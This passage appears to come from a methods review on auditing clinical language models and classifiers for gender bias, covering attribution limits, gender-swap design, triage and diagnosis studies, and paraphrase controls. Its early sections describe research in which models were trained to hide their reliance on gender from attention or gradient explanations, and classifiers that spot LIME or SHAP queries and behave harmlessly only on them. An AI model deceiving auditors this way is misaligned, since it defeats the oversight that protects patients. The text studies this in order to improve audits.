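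where A is the share of attention on gender words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to 0 when A is small and rises without limit as A approaches 1. BERT's average share of attention on gender words fell from 13.9% to about 0.01%, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. It could not have kept that accuracy without continuing to use gender.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways models can use gender words while giving them little attention. In a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word, information about a pronoun passes to neighbouring words before the model applies its attention weights. In a related task, identifying a person's gender, such a network remained more than 99% accurate after the team set the attention on gender words to zero. A simpler model could not pass information between words, so training gave the gender words larger embeddings,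 which made up for their small attention weights.

The manipulation also fooled people. Three graduate students judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions from the original recurrent classifier and for none from the manipulated one. They rated the manipulated explanations almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 versus 3.00 on a four-point scale).

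*Learning to Deceive* dealt with attention, but gradients can be manipulated similarly. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) used the same surgeon and physician biographies, among other tasks, and added a second network, Facade, that shifted the gradients towards the first word or stopwords. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which both query the classifier with edited inputs that look unlike real data. A classifier can therefore discriminate on real cases and behave harmlessly on the edited ones. For example, a LIME copy of a clinical note with half its words missing would be easy to recognise.

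These experiments prove that a model can rely heavily on gender even when gender terms receive low scores. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary classifiers, whose training does not reward low scores for gender terms. A search can find the reliance when nobody has hidden it. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) used an automated method to look for shortcuts in the same surgeon and physician task. Six of the method's top ten words, and nine of its top 50, were among the 12 gender words on Pruthi and colleagues' list.

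An explanation can mislead even when nobody has manipulated the model. BERT calculates several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. Before Pruthi and colleagues added the penalty, gender words received 13.9% of the attention on average across heads, but 99.7% in the head that gave them the most. An auditor could judge the same classifier very differently depending on which figure they looked at.

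Developers could also hide a classifier's reliance on gender terms by accident. Some training methods penalise large gradients on inputs that experts consider irrelevant. A hospital might do this for gender terms to try to make its classifier fairer, but the penalty would be similar to the one that Pruthi and colleagues used to deceive. The classifier might stop using the terms, or it might keep using them in a way that the gradients no longer show. Low gradient scores for "she" would then no longer be good evidence that the classifier ignores the word. Replacing "she" with "he" in real notes and rerunning the classifier would be a better test, since its output would change if it still depended on the word.

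### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Attribution scores can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the classifier. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the reference. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate term for each input, each input's score depends only on its own term.

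The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds to small changes in one input. For example, the output might rise with that input or not respond to it at all. It assumes that the reference lies outside the range of changes in question, and that the model could be any of a wide class of functions, which ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to represent. Under these conditions, every decision rule satisfies

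specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rule correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all the models considered. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so the rule is no better than guessing.

Two models with a single input show why. Let the reference be 0 and the real input be 1. The first model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. The second model's output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, and then rises to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 to 1. Completeness requires the score to be 1 for both models, but lowering the input slightly from 1 reduces only the second model's output. The general proof uses the same idea of changing the model's behaviour far from the real input until the scores match.

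A positive score therefore does not guarantee that increasing an input will raise the output, and an input with a score of zero may still affect the output. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients or LIME, although Sarpong and Commey present it as a limit on all attribution methods.

A worst-case result doesn't show whether trained models cause such problems in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about clinical notes.

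Attribution scores are also less reliable when inputs are correlated, and gender terms are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It also has a positive result for scores that apply to whole groups, which supports treating "Emily", "she" and the other gender terms in a note as one feature, as group deletion does.

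In response to their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest asking a narrower question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They calculate that checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten continuous inputs could take about 20,000 runs, under an assumption about how quickly its output can change. The check would detect more than 90% of the models that do respond, with no false positives.

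Testing gender terms usually takes far fewer runs because a pronoun has only a few alternatives. An auditor can run the classifier on a note about a girl and on the same note rewritten to describe a boy, then compare the outputs.

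## Swapping a patient's name and pronouns

A gender swap changes the patient's gender in a note and keeps the clinical content the same. The swap has to change every word that indicates the patient's gender. In the toy classifier, changing only "Emily" to "Jacob" or only "she" to "he" leaves the logit at 1, because the other word still indicates a girl. Changing both lowers it to 0.

Group deletion would give the same result here only because male terms don't affect the logit. If "he" lowered the logit by 1, the swap would lower it by 2 and deletion by 1.

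### Changing the right words

*Sense and Sensitivity* gives a language model written rules for the swap. The model swaps male and female pronouns, changes "52-year-old male" to "52-year-old female" and "28F" to "28M", swaps "mother" with "father" and "wife" with "husband", and copies everything else word for word. A language model handles some of this better than find-and-replace. For example, "her" has to become "his" in "her pain" but "him" in "the nurse helped her".

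Swapping family words along with the patient's gender makes sense for spouses, because changing "her husband" to "his husband" would also change the patient's apparent sexual orientation. For parents, swapping these words can alter the medical history. In a sample note from *DeVisE* (Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues, 2026), the patient's father died of coronary artery disease and her mother had stomach cancer. Swapping "father" and "mother" would give each parent the other's disease. If the mother had breast cancer, the swapped note would assign it to the father, and breast cancer is much rarer in men. It is safer to change only words that refer to the patient or imply the patient's gender. In a child's record, for example, "she" would stay unchanged where it refers to the mother.

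Tagliabue and colleagues checked their edits with software that lists every difference between two files. This catches words that changed by mistake, but not a pronoun that should have changed and didn't.

Some cases cannot be swapped sensibly. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 4,577 obstetric visits before sampling, as well as the 22 sex-specific cases mentioned earlier. Its listed exclusions are based on the patient's complaint, but the swap leaves the medication list unchanged. A record changed from female to male could therefore still list a contraceptive pill, so researchers should also screen medications and past procedures.

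### Names signal more than gender

The race, age and social class that a first name suggests can also affect a model's output. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six language models choose between two first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were white, older, more popular and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The preferences depended heavily on the sentence.

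A model's predictions can also depend on features of a name that have little to do with the person. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examines the influence of the number of tokens in a name separately from that of its demographic associations. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023) cites earlier research in which models linked certain names to negative sentiment or to public figures. If a prediction changes when "Emily" becomes "Jacob", any of these differences could be responsible.

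Using many names reduces the influence of individual ones. Suppose that each name has its own effect on the logit, unrelated to gender, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a study uses one name per gender, the chance difference between the two names has a standard deviation of 0.71. With 20 names per gender, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.16. But averaging does not remove systematic differences. If the men's names tend to sound older than the women's, the estimated gender effect will include any effect of perceived age. Adding more such names makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

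For this reason, researchers also match the names. *EQUITRIAGE* has 20 names for each gender within each of four racial groups, so a Black woman called Keisha becomes a Black man called DeShawn. The paper doesn't mention matching names by birth year or social class. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) combined common surnames from four racial groups with ten first names that a language model suggested for each race and gender. The researchers then had people read 198 texts containing the names, and most readers identified the intended race and gender. Researchers could use the same check for age and class.

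### Measuring the change

Let x_i^F and x_i^M be the female and male versions of note i, and let N be the number of pairs. Three measures are common:

flip rate = (pairs with different predicted classes) / N

mean change in probability = (1/N) Σ_i [p(x_i^F) − p(x_i^M)]

directional ratio = n_F / n_M.

For triage, n_F is the number of pairs in which the female version gets the less urgent level, and n_M is the number in which the male version does. A ratio of 1 means the flips favour neither gender.

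The flip rate misses any change that does not cross the cut-off, as in the toy example. Opposite effects in different notes can cancel out in the mean change, as they can in averaged attribution scores. The directional ratio doesn't show how common flips are, since 20 flips against 10 gives a ratio of 2 whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000.

A fourth measure is the net difference, (n_F − n_M) / N. If a model sometimes changes its answer at random, the extra flips should fall about equally in both directions. They raise the flip rate and pull the directional ratio towards 1, but on average they leave the net difference unchanged.

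### Early tests of clinical models

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hurtful Words*, approached the problem from the opposite direction, by giving a model a medical condition and having it predict the patient's gender. They took SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the MIMIC-III hospital notes. They then wrote templates in the style of those notes, such as one about a 45-year-old with a history of diabetes, and left a blank for the gender word. For each word they calculated

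score = log(p / p_prior),

where p is the model's probability for the word in that sentence and p_prior corrects for how readily the model predicts the word anyway.

Scores for male and female words differed significantly for two of eight topics before the extra training and for seven after it. For diabetes, the score for male words rose from 0.10 to 0.21, while the score for female words fell from 0.25 to −0.87. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to the notes, in which most patients with these conditions were men. High blood pressure, for example, is about equally common in men and women, but men made up 56% of the patients whose notes mentioned it. Mental illness does not fit this explanation, because women were a slight majority of those patients and the trained model still favoured male words.

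These results show that pretraining on clinical notes can teach a model associations between gender and illness, but not that a classifier built on the model uses them. If the model predicts the word "male" near "diabetes", the classifier won't necessarily predict diabetes more often for men, since its final layer may give that information no weight.

Two years later, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested the classifiers' predictions directly. They made a female, a male and a transgender version of each of 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III by changing the mention of gender and all the pronouns, presumably including those that referred to relatives. The notes contain no real names, so the test did not cover names.

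They compared three BERT models that differed in their pretraining but had learned to predict diagnoses and death in hospital from the same notes with the same settings. The models were almost equally accurate, with an AUROC of 0.828 to 0.838 for diagnoses. Average predicted mortality hardly depended on whether the patient was male or female:

| Model | Female | Male | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
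| PubMedBERT | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| CORe | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.229 |
| BioBERT | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.117 |

The models differed much more in how gender affected their predicted diagnoses. PubMedBERT, which had the highest AUROC, was also the most sensitive to gender, and it lowered the probability of most diagnoses when the note described the patient as transgender. Only seven training cases mentioned that a patient was transgender. BioBERT's clearest change was a lower probability of urinary tract disorders for men, which is medically plausible. Differences between the groups were about ten times larger in the training data than in the predictions, so the models seem to have used gender as one factor among many.

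The charts of these results show each group's average prediction minus the mean of the other two groups, which can make a model look sensitive to "she" and "he" when it is mostly responding to "transgender". For PubMedBERT's mortality predictions, the score is +0.0055 for women and +0.0025 for men, mainly because the transgender average is low. The predictions for the female and male versions differ by only 0.002.

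Van Aken and colleagues' results support their conclusion that models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. It is less clear that pretraining caused the differences, because the random seed used in training can also change how a clinical classifier treats demographic groups (see the section on children's anxiety), and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

### Five language models assign triage levels

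*EQUITRIAGE*, published in May 2026, used gender swaps to test prompted language models on a much larger scale. The models assigned levels on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The researchers built 9,368 short cases from a Boston emergency department's records. Each case begins with a line such as "Keisha, 59-year-old female", followed by the complaint, vital signs, history and medications. They made a second version of 9,346 cases with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group.

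Five models assessed both versions with four different prompts, for a total of 374,275 completed assessments. The table gives the results for the standard prompt and for a "blind" prompt, for which the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender. The net difference is calculated from the published flip rates and ratios, and is positive when the female version was more often rated the less urgent of the two.

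| Model | Flip rate | Directional ratio (95% interval) | Net difference (percentage points) | Flip rate, blind | Ratio, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | +4.4 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | +1.7 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | +0.5 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | −0.5 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
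| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | −1.8 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

All five flip rates exceeded 5%, the limit for random variation that the researchers had set in advance. DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent level more than twice as often as the male version. Gemini showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Nemotron's ratio looks close to neutral, but its net difference is about as large as Gemini's and in the opposite direction.

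An earlier French study, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), also used gender-swapped pairs. According to *EQUITRIAGE*, it found that identical cases received a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. *EQUITRIAGE* calls its own ratios of 1.11 to 2.15 substantially larger, but a ratio can't be compared with a difference in frequency. If the 2.1% means percentage points, it falls between the net differences for Gemini and DeepSeek.

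The largest disparities were in chest pain. DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio was 4.8. The models relied on gender here, but that is not necessarily medically wrong, because heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age. However, missed heart attacks in women are a well-known danger, and a model that rates women's chest pain as less urgent could add to it. Gemini's overall ratio rose with age, from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those over 64. The paper contrasts this with heart attack research, which found that excess deaths among women were greatest in younger patients.

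DeepSeek's results also show that a model can rely on a patient's gender even when its triage levels show little disparity between women and men. Among patients it assigned the same level, the shares of women and men who were admitted, were transferred or died differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A hospital that checked only whether each level meant the same for both genders would have missed the model's reliance on gender.

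### Flips between identical texts

A flip is evidence of reliance only if the model would give the same answer each time it received the same text. To test this, the researchers ran 500 cases through Gemini twice. Two of the 499 valid pairs (0.4%) received different levels. The researchers did not run this test on the other four models, and they used a different cloud service from the one that produced Gemini's main results.

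The blind prompt is a better check, although the paper presents it mainly as a way to reduce bias. It removes the whole line with the name, age and gender, and replaces any remaining pronouns with "they" and "their". The two versions of a case differed only in those words, so after blinding they should be identical, as they are in the paper's own example. A flip between two blinded versions can't be an effect of gender, because both texts give the same information about it.

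Nemotron still gave different levels to 63.5% of the blinded pairs, close to the 67% expected if it had picked each level at random from three equally likely options. The 63.5% therefore appears to measure how much Nemotron's answers vary when it is given the same text twice, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The paper instead says that blinding increased Nemotron's flip rate, which seems to imply that the remaining flips were still related to gender.

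The blind prompt also removes age, which may make cases harder to judge, so its flip rate is only a rough estimate of the noise under the standard prompt. DeepSeek and Mistral flipped about as often on identical texts as on swapped ones, so their flip rates are no evidence that they rely on gender. Gemini's rate fell from 11.7% on swapped texts to 0.5% on identical ones, and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell from 9.9% to 4.8%. Both models responded to something that the swap changed, but this could include the new name itself or a general sensitivity to small edits, which researchers can measure with paraphrase controls.

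DeepSeek's flips favoured one gender by more than two to one. Random flips would not produce that imbalance, and the directional ratio was exactly 1.00 when the texts were identical. DeepSeek therefore relied on the patient's apparent gender, but its 12% flip rate does not show how many patients this affected. Assessing each version several times and comparing the averages would give a better estimate of that number.

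Results from the other two prompts also show why one measure is not enough. When the models were told to ignore demographics, Gemini's ratio fell to 1.10, while DeepSeek's barely changed, at 2.12. When they were told to reason step by step, DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.35, but its flip rate rose to 57.5%, so the net difference against women grew from 4.4 to about 8.6 percentage points.

### Separating names from gender words

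A swap that changes both the name and the gender words does not show which of them mattered. The researchers therefore ran three more tests on Gemini and DeepSeek, the two models that most clearly gave women less urgent levels.

| What changed | Gemini flip rate | Gemini ratio | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender words | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender words only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
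| Name only, to another of the same gender | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name and gender words removed, age kept | 18.0% | 0.95 | 12.9% | 1.25 |

*EQUITRIAGE* concludes that the two models are biased through opposite mechanisms. In DeepSeek, the gender words alone disadvantage women, whereas in Gemini the disadvantage appears only when the name changes too. The paper suggests that a name matching the gender words stabilises Gemini's predictions, which would explain why changing both flipped fewer predictions than changing either one alone.

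A difference between cloud services may explain Gemini's numbers more simply. The main results came from one service and the extra tests from another. Each extra test compared one new answer per case with the model's answer to the original case, which apparently came from the first service. If the two services gave different levels to many identical texts, all three extra tests would have high flip rates whatever the edit was. This fits the results, since three quite different edits all gave rates between 18% and 19%. The 0.4% from the repeated test does not rule it out, because both of those runs used the second service. The ratio of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that gender words alone had no directional effect in Gemini.

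The DeepSeek tests are easier to interpret because they all used the same service. The net difference is about 2.4 percentage points when only the gender words change and 4.4 when the name changes too. Names therefore seem to contribute, even though the ratio for the name-only test was close to 1. That test replaced each name with another of the same gender, so it could not detect an effect of the gender a name suggests.

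A fuller design would use all four combinations of name and gender word:

| | "female" | "male" |
|---|---|---|
| "Keisha" | original | gender word changed |
| "DeShawn" | name changed | both changed |

The researchers tested three of these four. They did not test "DeShawn, 59-year-old female", which would show how much a man's name changes the result while the gender word stays the same. One drawback of mismatched cases is that a model might treat "Keisha, 59-year-old male" as an error or as a sign that the patient is transgender.

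The male and female versions of a case give the same age, so age alone cannot make a model treat them differently. *EQUITRIAGE* nevertheless attributes DeepSeek's remaining ratio of 1.25, in the last row of the results, to the patient's age. The test appears to compare each original, which still states the patient's gender, with a version that does not, so a ratio above 1 could reflect DeepSeek's response to the gender words in the original.

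### Full notes and short vignettes

The cases in *EQUITRIAGE* are a few lines long, and the first line gives the patient's gender. Tagliabue and colleagues compared short texts with real notes. They took 1,001 discharge summaries of intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV and kept only the information available on admission. They also made a template version of each summary that listed only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. They then changed one item at a time and had eight language models predict death in hospital and length of stay in intensive care.

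They recorded the probability of each possible answer, so they could measure shifts too small to cause a flip. For the length of stay, they sorted patients into four groups and calculated

expected stay = Σ_l p(l | x) × μ_l,

where p(l | x) is the predicted probability of group l for note x, and μ_l is the average stay in that group.

Changing a patient's gender or race had small average effects on the expected length of stay, but it changed the predicted group in up to 23% of cases, depending on the model. Where gender had a significant effect, most models predicted shorter stays for women. Predictions shifted the most in Phi4-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, and the least in Qwen-2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

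These flips are hard to interpret clinically because the models could barely do the task. Their accuracy ranged from 23% to 31%, while guessing among the four roughly equal groups of patients would be right about 25% of the time. When a model has little basis for choosing between two groups, the word "female" can be enough to change its prediction. The same word might matter much less in a task that the model performs well.

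The comparison of note types is more informative, although the published averages are for vital signs. Changing a vital sign altered the predicted length of stay in 3.4% of cases with real notes and 29.0% with templates, presumably because the rest of a real note dilutes the effect of any single fact. If the same is true of gender, audits that use short cases will overstate how much a single mention of gender matters in a full record. But a full record also repeats the patient's gender many times. The paper describes the gender edit as a change to one variable and does not mention pronouns. If "female" became "male" while "she" remained elsewhere in the note, the test would be incomplete, just as it would be if only Emily's name were changed.

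*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, published in September 2026, avoids problems with names and gendered pronouns by leaving them out. Each of its 1,152 invented cases begins with a description such as "an adolescent woman", together with the patient's ethnicity, income, English proficiency and type of neighbourhood. The clinical part refers to the patient as "they" and is identical, character for character, in both cases in a pair. The researchers wrote "Latine" instead of "Latino" or "Latina", which would have revealed the patient's gender.

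Half of the cases clearly described anorexia, and the other half were ambiguous. Ten language model versions from five families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, each had to give the single most likely diagnosis. In the clear cases, nearly all answers were anorexia, whatever the patient's gender. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed anorexia in 17.5% of female patients and 29.8% of male patients. After adjustment for the other characteristics, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis for female patients were 0.43 times those for male patients (95% interval 0.37 to 0.49).

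A study that used only clear cases would have found no effect of gender. The models generally diagnosed anorexia more often in men, which is surprising because clinicians typically picture a person with anorexia as a young woman. The pattern was reversed only among Latine patients, with women receiving the diagnosis in 99 of 720 answers and men in only 7. Two of the ten models, the smaller versions of Llama and Mistral, also diagnosed anorexia more often in women.

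Random variation is unlikely to explain the overall difference. When the researchers reran 192 cases on eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Half of those cases were clear ones that nearly always get the same answer, so the rate of change in the ambiguous cases could be as high as 5%. But random changes should not favour one gender.

A bigger limitation is how little the clinical material varies. The 576 ambiguous cases combine 192 patient descriptions with three styles of wording, so the results may depend on as few as three clinical texts. The thousands of answers make the estimate precise for those texts, but they provide little evidence about other patients with eating problems. It is also unclear whether the models underdiagnosed women. The patient in the published example of an ambiguous case has lost weight, denies being preoccupied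 with food, and has a flat mood and little motivation to eat, so depression seems at least as plausible as anorexia.

### The effect of the words and the effect of gender

A carefully built swap identifies the effect of particular words in a particular note. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that if the two versions receive different diagnoses, the demographic change caused the difference, but its design cannot show why the model responded to that change. For example, if DeepSeek treated a woman's chest pain as less urgent, the swap would give the same result whether the model did so because it had learned that heart attacks are more common in men, because it had learned from descriptions of hospitals that took women's pain less seriously, or for some other reason.

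The effect of the words is also narrower than the effect of being a girl or a boy. Both the eating disorder study and *EQUITRIAGE* refer to counterfactual fairness, the idea that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. But if Emily had been a boy, her doctor might have asked different questions and written a different note. A swap changes only the words in her note that identify her as a girl, so it cannot detect the effect of such differences.

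An average over many notes depends on which notes the researchers chose. *EQUITRIAGE* sampled similar numbers of cases from each triage level, so patients at the most urgent level make up 16.8% of its cases but only 5.9% of the emergency department's visits. Its flip rates and ratios would probably be different for the department's actual mix of patients.

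## Separating a gender effect from sensitivity to any rewording

A gender swap changes a note's wording as well as the patient's gender, and language models often change their answers when someone merely rewords a question. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace argue that a flip rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The rate is evidence of a gender effect only if it exceeds the flip rate after an equally large edit that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase.

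In one paper's opening example, a language model with 8 billion parameters answered 919 diagnosis questions from medical exams. It changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was swapped and 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased instead.

### One treatment in several versions

The argument comes from causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of interventions. Suppose researchers want to know how losing 10 kilograms affects a person's risk of death. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or cancer, which affect that risk very differently, so the question has no single answer until the researchers specify how the weight is lost. The assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect is called treatment variation irrelevance.

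A researcher can change the gender in a text only by choosing particular words, for example by changing "28F" to "28M", replacing every pronoun or adding a sentence that states the patient's sex. Each edit also alters the grammar, the length or the mix of common and rare words, and a model may respond to any of these side effects.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added openings such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to 150 exam questions. The additions changed 20.3% of the answers that six models had given to the original questions. But the code used 45 as the default age, even for a case about a newborn. The 20.3% therefore combines the effects of race, sex, age and an awkward extra clause, and the researchers describe the exercise as a stress test.

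One remedy is to word the gender swap in several ways and check that the result stays the same. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much rewording alone changes the predictions, and compare the swap's effect with that.

### Matching the paraphrase to the swap

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Swap the patient's gender and calculate the share of tokens that changed.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original note, keeping its meaning and changing a similar share of tokens.
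3. Run the model under test on the original, the swapped note and the paraphrase, and record the probability of each possible answer.
4. For each note, measure how far the swap moved the probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Use a paired test to check whether the swap moved them further on average.

In a 58-token message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changed one token. The paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of the pain. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, with up to 50 attempts to get each one within half a percentage point of the target. It succeeded for 196 of 200 edits that swapped or removed gender.

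The matching matters because larger paraphrases flip more predictions. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavily rewritten note would therefore make almost any gender effect look unremarkable.

### Measuring size and direction

Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original note, and Q its probabilities after an edit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

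JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = Σ_k P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)].

M is the average of the two sets of probabilities, and k runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Unlike the flip rate, it registers a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. For each note i, the researcher calculates

D_i = JSD(original, swap) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

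and uses a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the average of D_i is above 0.

The divergence has no sign, so it does not show whether female patients receive higher or lower scores. A signed regression does:

y_i(swap) − y_i(paraphrase) = β d_i + ε_i.

Here y is a logit, ε_i is noise, and d_i is +1 if the swap made the patient female and −1 if it made the patient male. The estimate of β is the average, over all swaps, of d_i times the difference on the left. If half the swaps go in each direction, any constant shift from editing a note cancels out.

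The two kinds of measure can disagree, as in this example of four children's notes scored by an anxiety classifier with a cut-off of 0.5. Each cell gives the logit, with the probability in brackets.

| Original note | Original | Gender swapped | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl 1 | 0.2 (0.55) | −0.2 (0.45) | −0.2 (0.45) |
| Girl 2 | 1.0 (0.73) | 0.6 (0.65) | 1.4 (0.80) |
| Boy 1 | −0.6 (0.35) | −0.2 (0.45) | −1.0 (0.27) |
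| Boy 2 | −1.0 (0.27) | −0.6 (0.35) | −0.6 (0.35) |

The swap and the paraphrase each flip the prediction for one note out of four, the first girl's. Their average divergences are nearly the same, 0.0066 for the swap and 0.0061 for the paraphrase. But the female version of every note has a logit 0.4 higher than the male version, so β is 0.4. The paraphrases raise two logits and lower two, with no relation to gender. An auditor who compared only flip rates or divergences would miss this consistent gender effect.

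### Exam questions

Yang and colleagues ran the exam questions through two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion (70B).

| Model | Flips, gender | Flips, paraphrase | p | JSD, gender | JSD, paraphrase | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.29 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.02 |

The larger model was about half as sensitive to both kinds of edit, but it was the only model for which the gender swap had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase. This does not show that the larger model relies more on gender. The published p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 percentage points for the smaller model's excess flips and 0 to +3 for the larger model's, so the true excess could easily be the same in both. The larger model's result would also not be significant after a Bonferroni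 correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here four. The models differ in more than size, since one is based on Qwen and the other on Llama.

### MedPerturb and its re-analysis

The same team then revisited an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to swap or remove the patient's gender in 100 patient messages and case summaries. The model also rewrote them in an uncertain tone or a "colorful" one, with words like "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then judged whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed tests or other resources.

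Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. The models scored lower than the students on nearly every comparison, and the researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence human experts.

Mutual information is a poor measure for this comparison because it also depends on how varied the answers are. With natural logarithms, a rater who never changes an answer scores 0.69 if half of the answers are "yes", but only 0.06 if 99% are. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources, while the students' answers were more balanced. The models could therefore have scored lower even if they were as stable as the students.

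Yang and colleagues repeated the model part of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and added matched paraphrases. Of 120 tests (four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models), only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for the colorful tone on the 8B model. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect on either model beyond that of a paraphrase or an added irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment."

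The gender swap changed the 70B model's answers to two of the three questions more than rerunning the same text did. But the results don't show that the swap changed them more than other small edits do. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the random variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

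The re-analysis weakens the claim about gender, but it cannot show whether models are less stable than clinicians, because no clinician read the paraphrases. Its measures also don't show whether female patients received more or less care, so a consistent effect like the one in the four-note example could have gone undetected, especially with only 100 texts.

### A directional effect in biographies

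The signed regression worked well on a task outside medicine. Yang and colleagues had two Qwen models classify the people in 4,472 short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the logit for "professor" by 0.52 in the 8B model and 0.49 in the 32B model, with p-values far below 10⁻¹².

The swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. The models' logits typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model's excess flips were no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the regression still gave a shift of 0.55.

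The effect is well established but would rarely matter for these decisions. It could matter more in a clinical classifier like those in the children's anxiety study, which made many predictions close to the cut-off.

### Is a paraphrase the right comparison?

A paraphrase is a fair control only if it preserves the meaning, which language models do not reliably do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. In a clinical note, even a small change can matter. "Fairly intense" pain may sound slightly worse than "somewhat intense" pain, and a classifier that responds to the difference is not making a mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes inflate the baseline, which makes a real gender effect harder to detect.

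A paraphrase that changes as many tokens as a gender swap may still change more important ones, because it can reword the chief complaint while the swap leaves the symptoms untouched. An auditor could instead paraphrase only sentences without symptoms, or replace a girl's name with another equally common girl's name.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), a study of bias outside medicine, uses a placebo word. It inserts "standing" where other versions have "White" or "Black", then subtracts the effect of "standing" from the effects of those words. Across five models, "standing" changed the average F1 score by −0.008, compared with +0.025 for "White" and +0.102 for "Black". Using a placebo word keeps the grammar constant and doesn't require a language model. However, a single word may have its own peculiarities, so several would be better.

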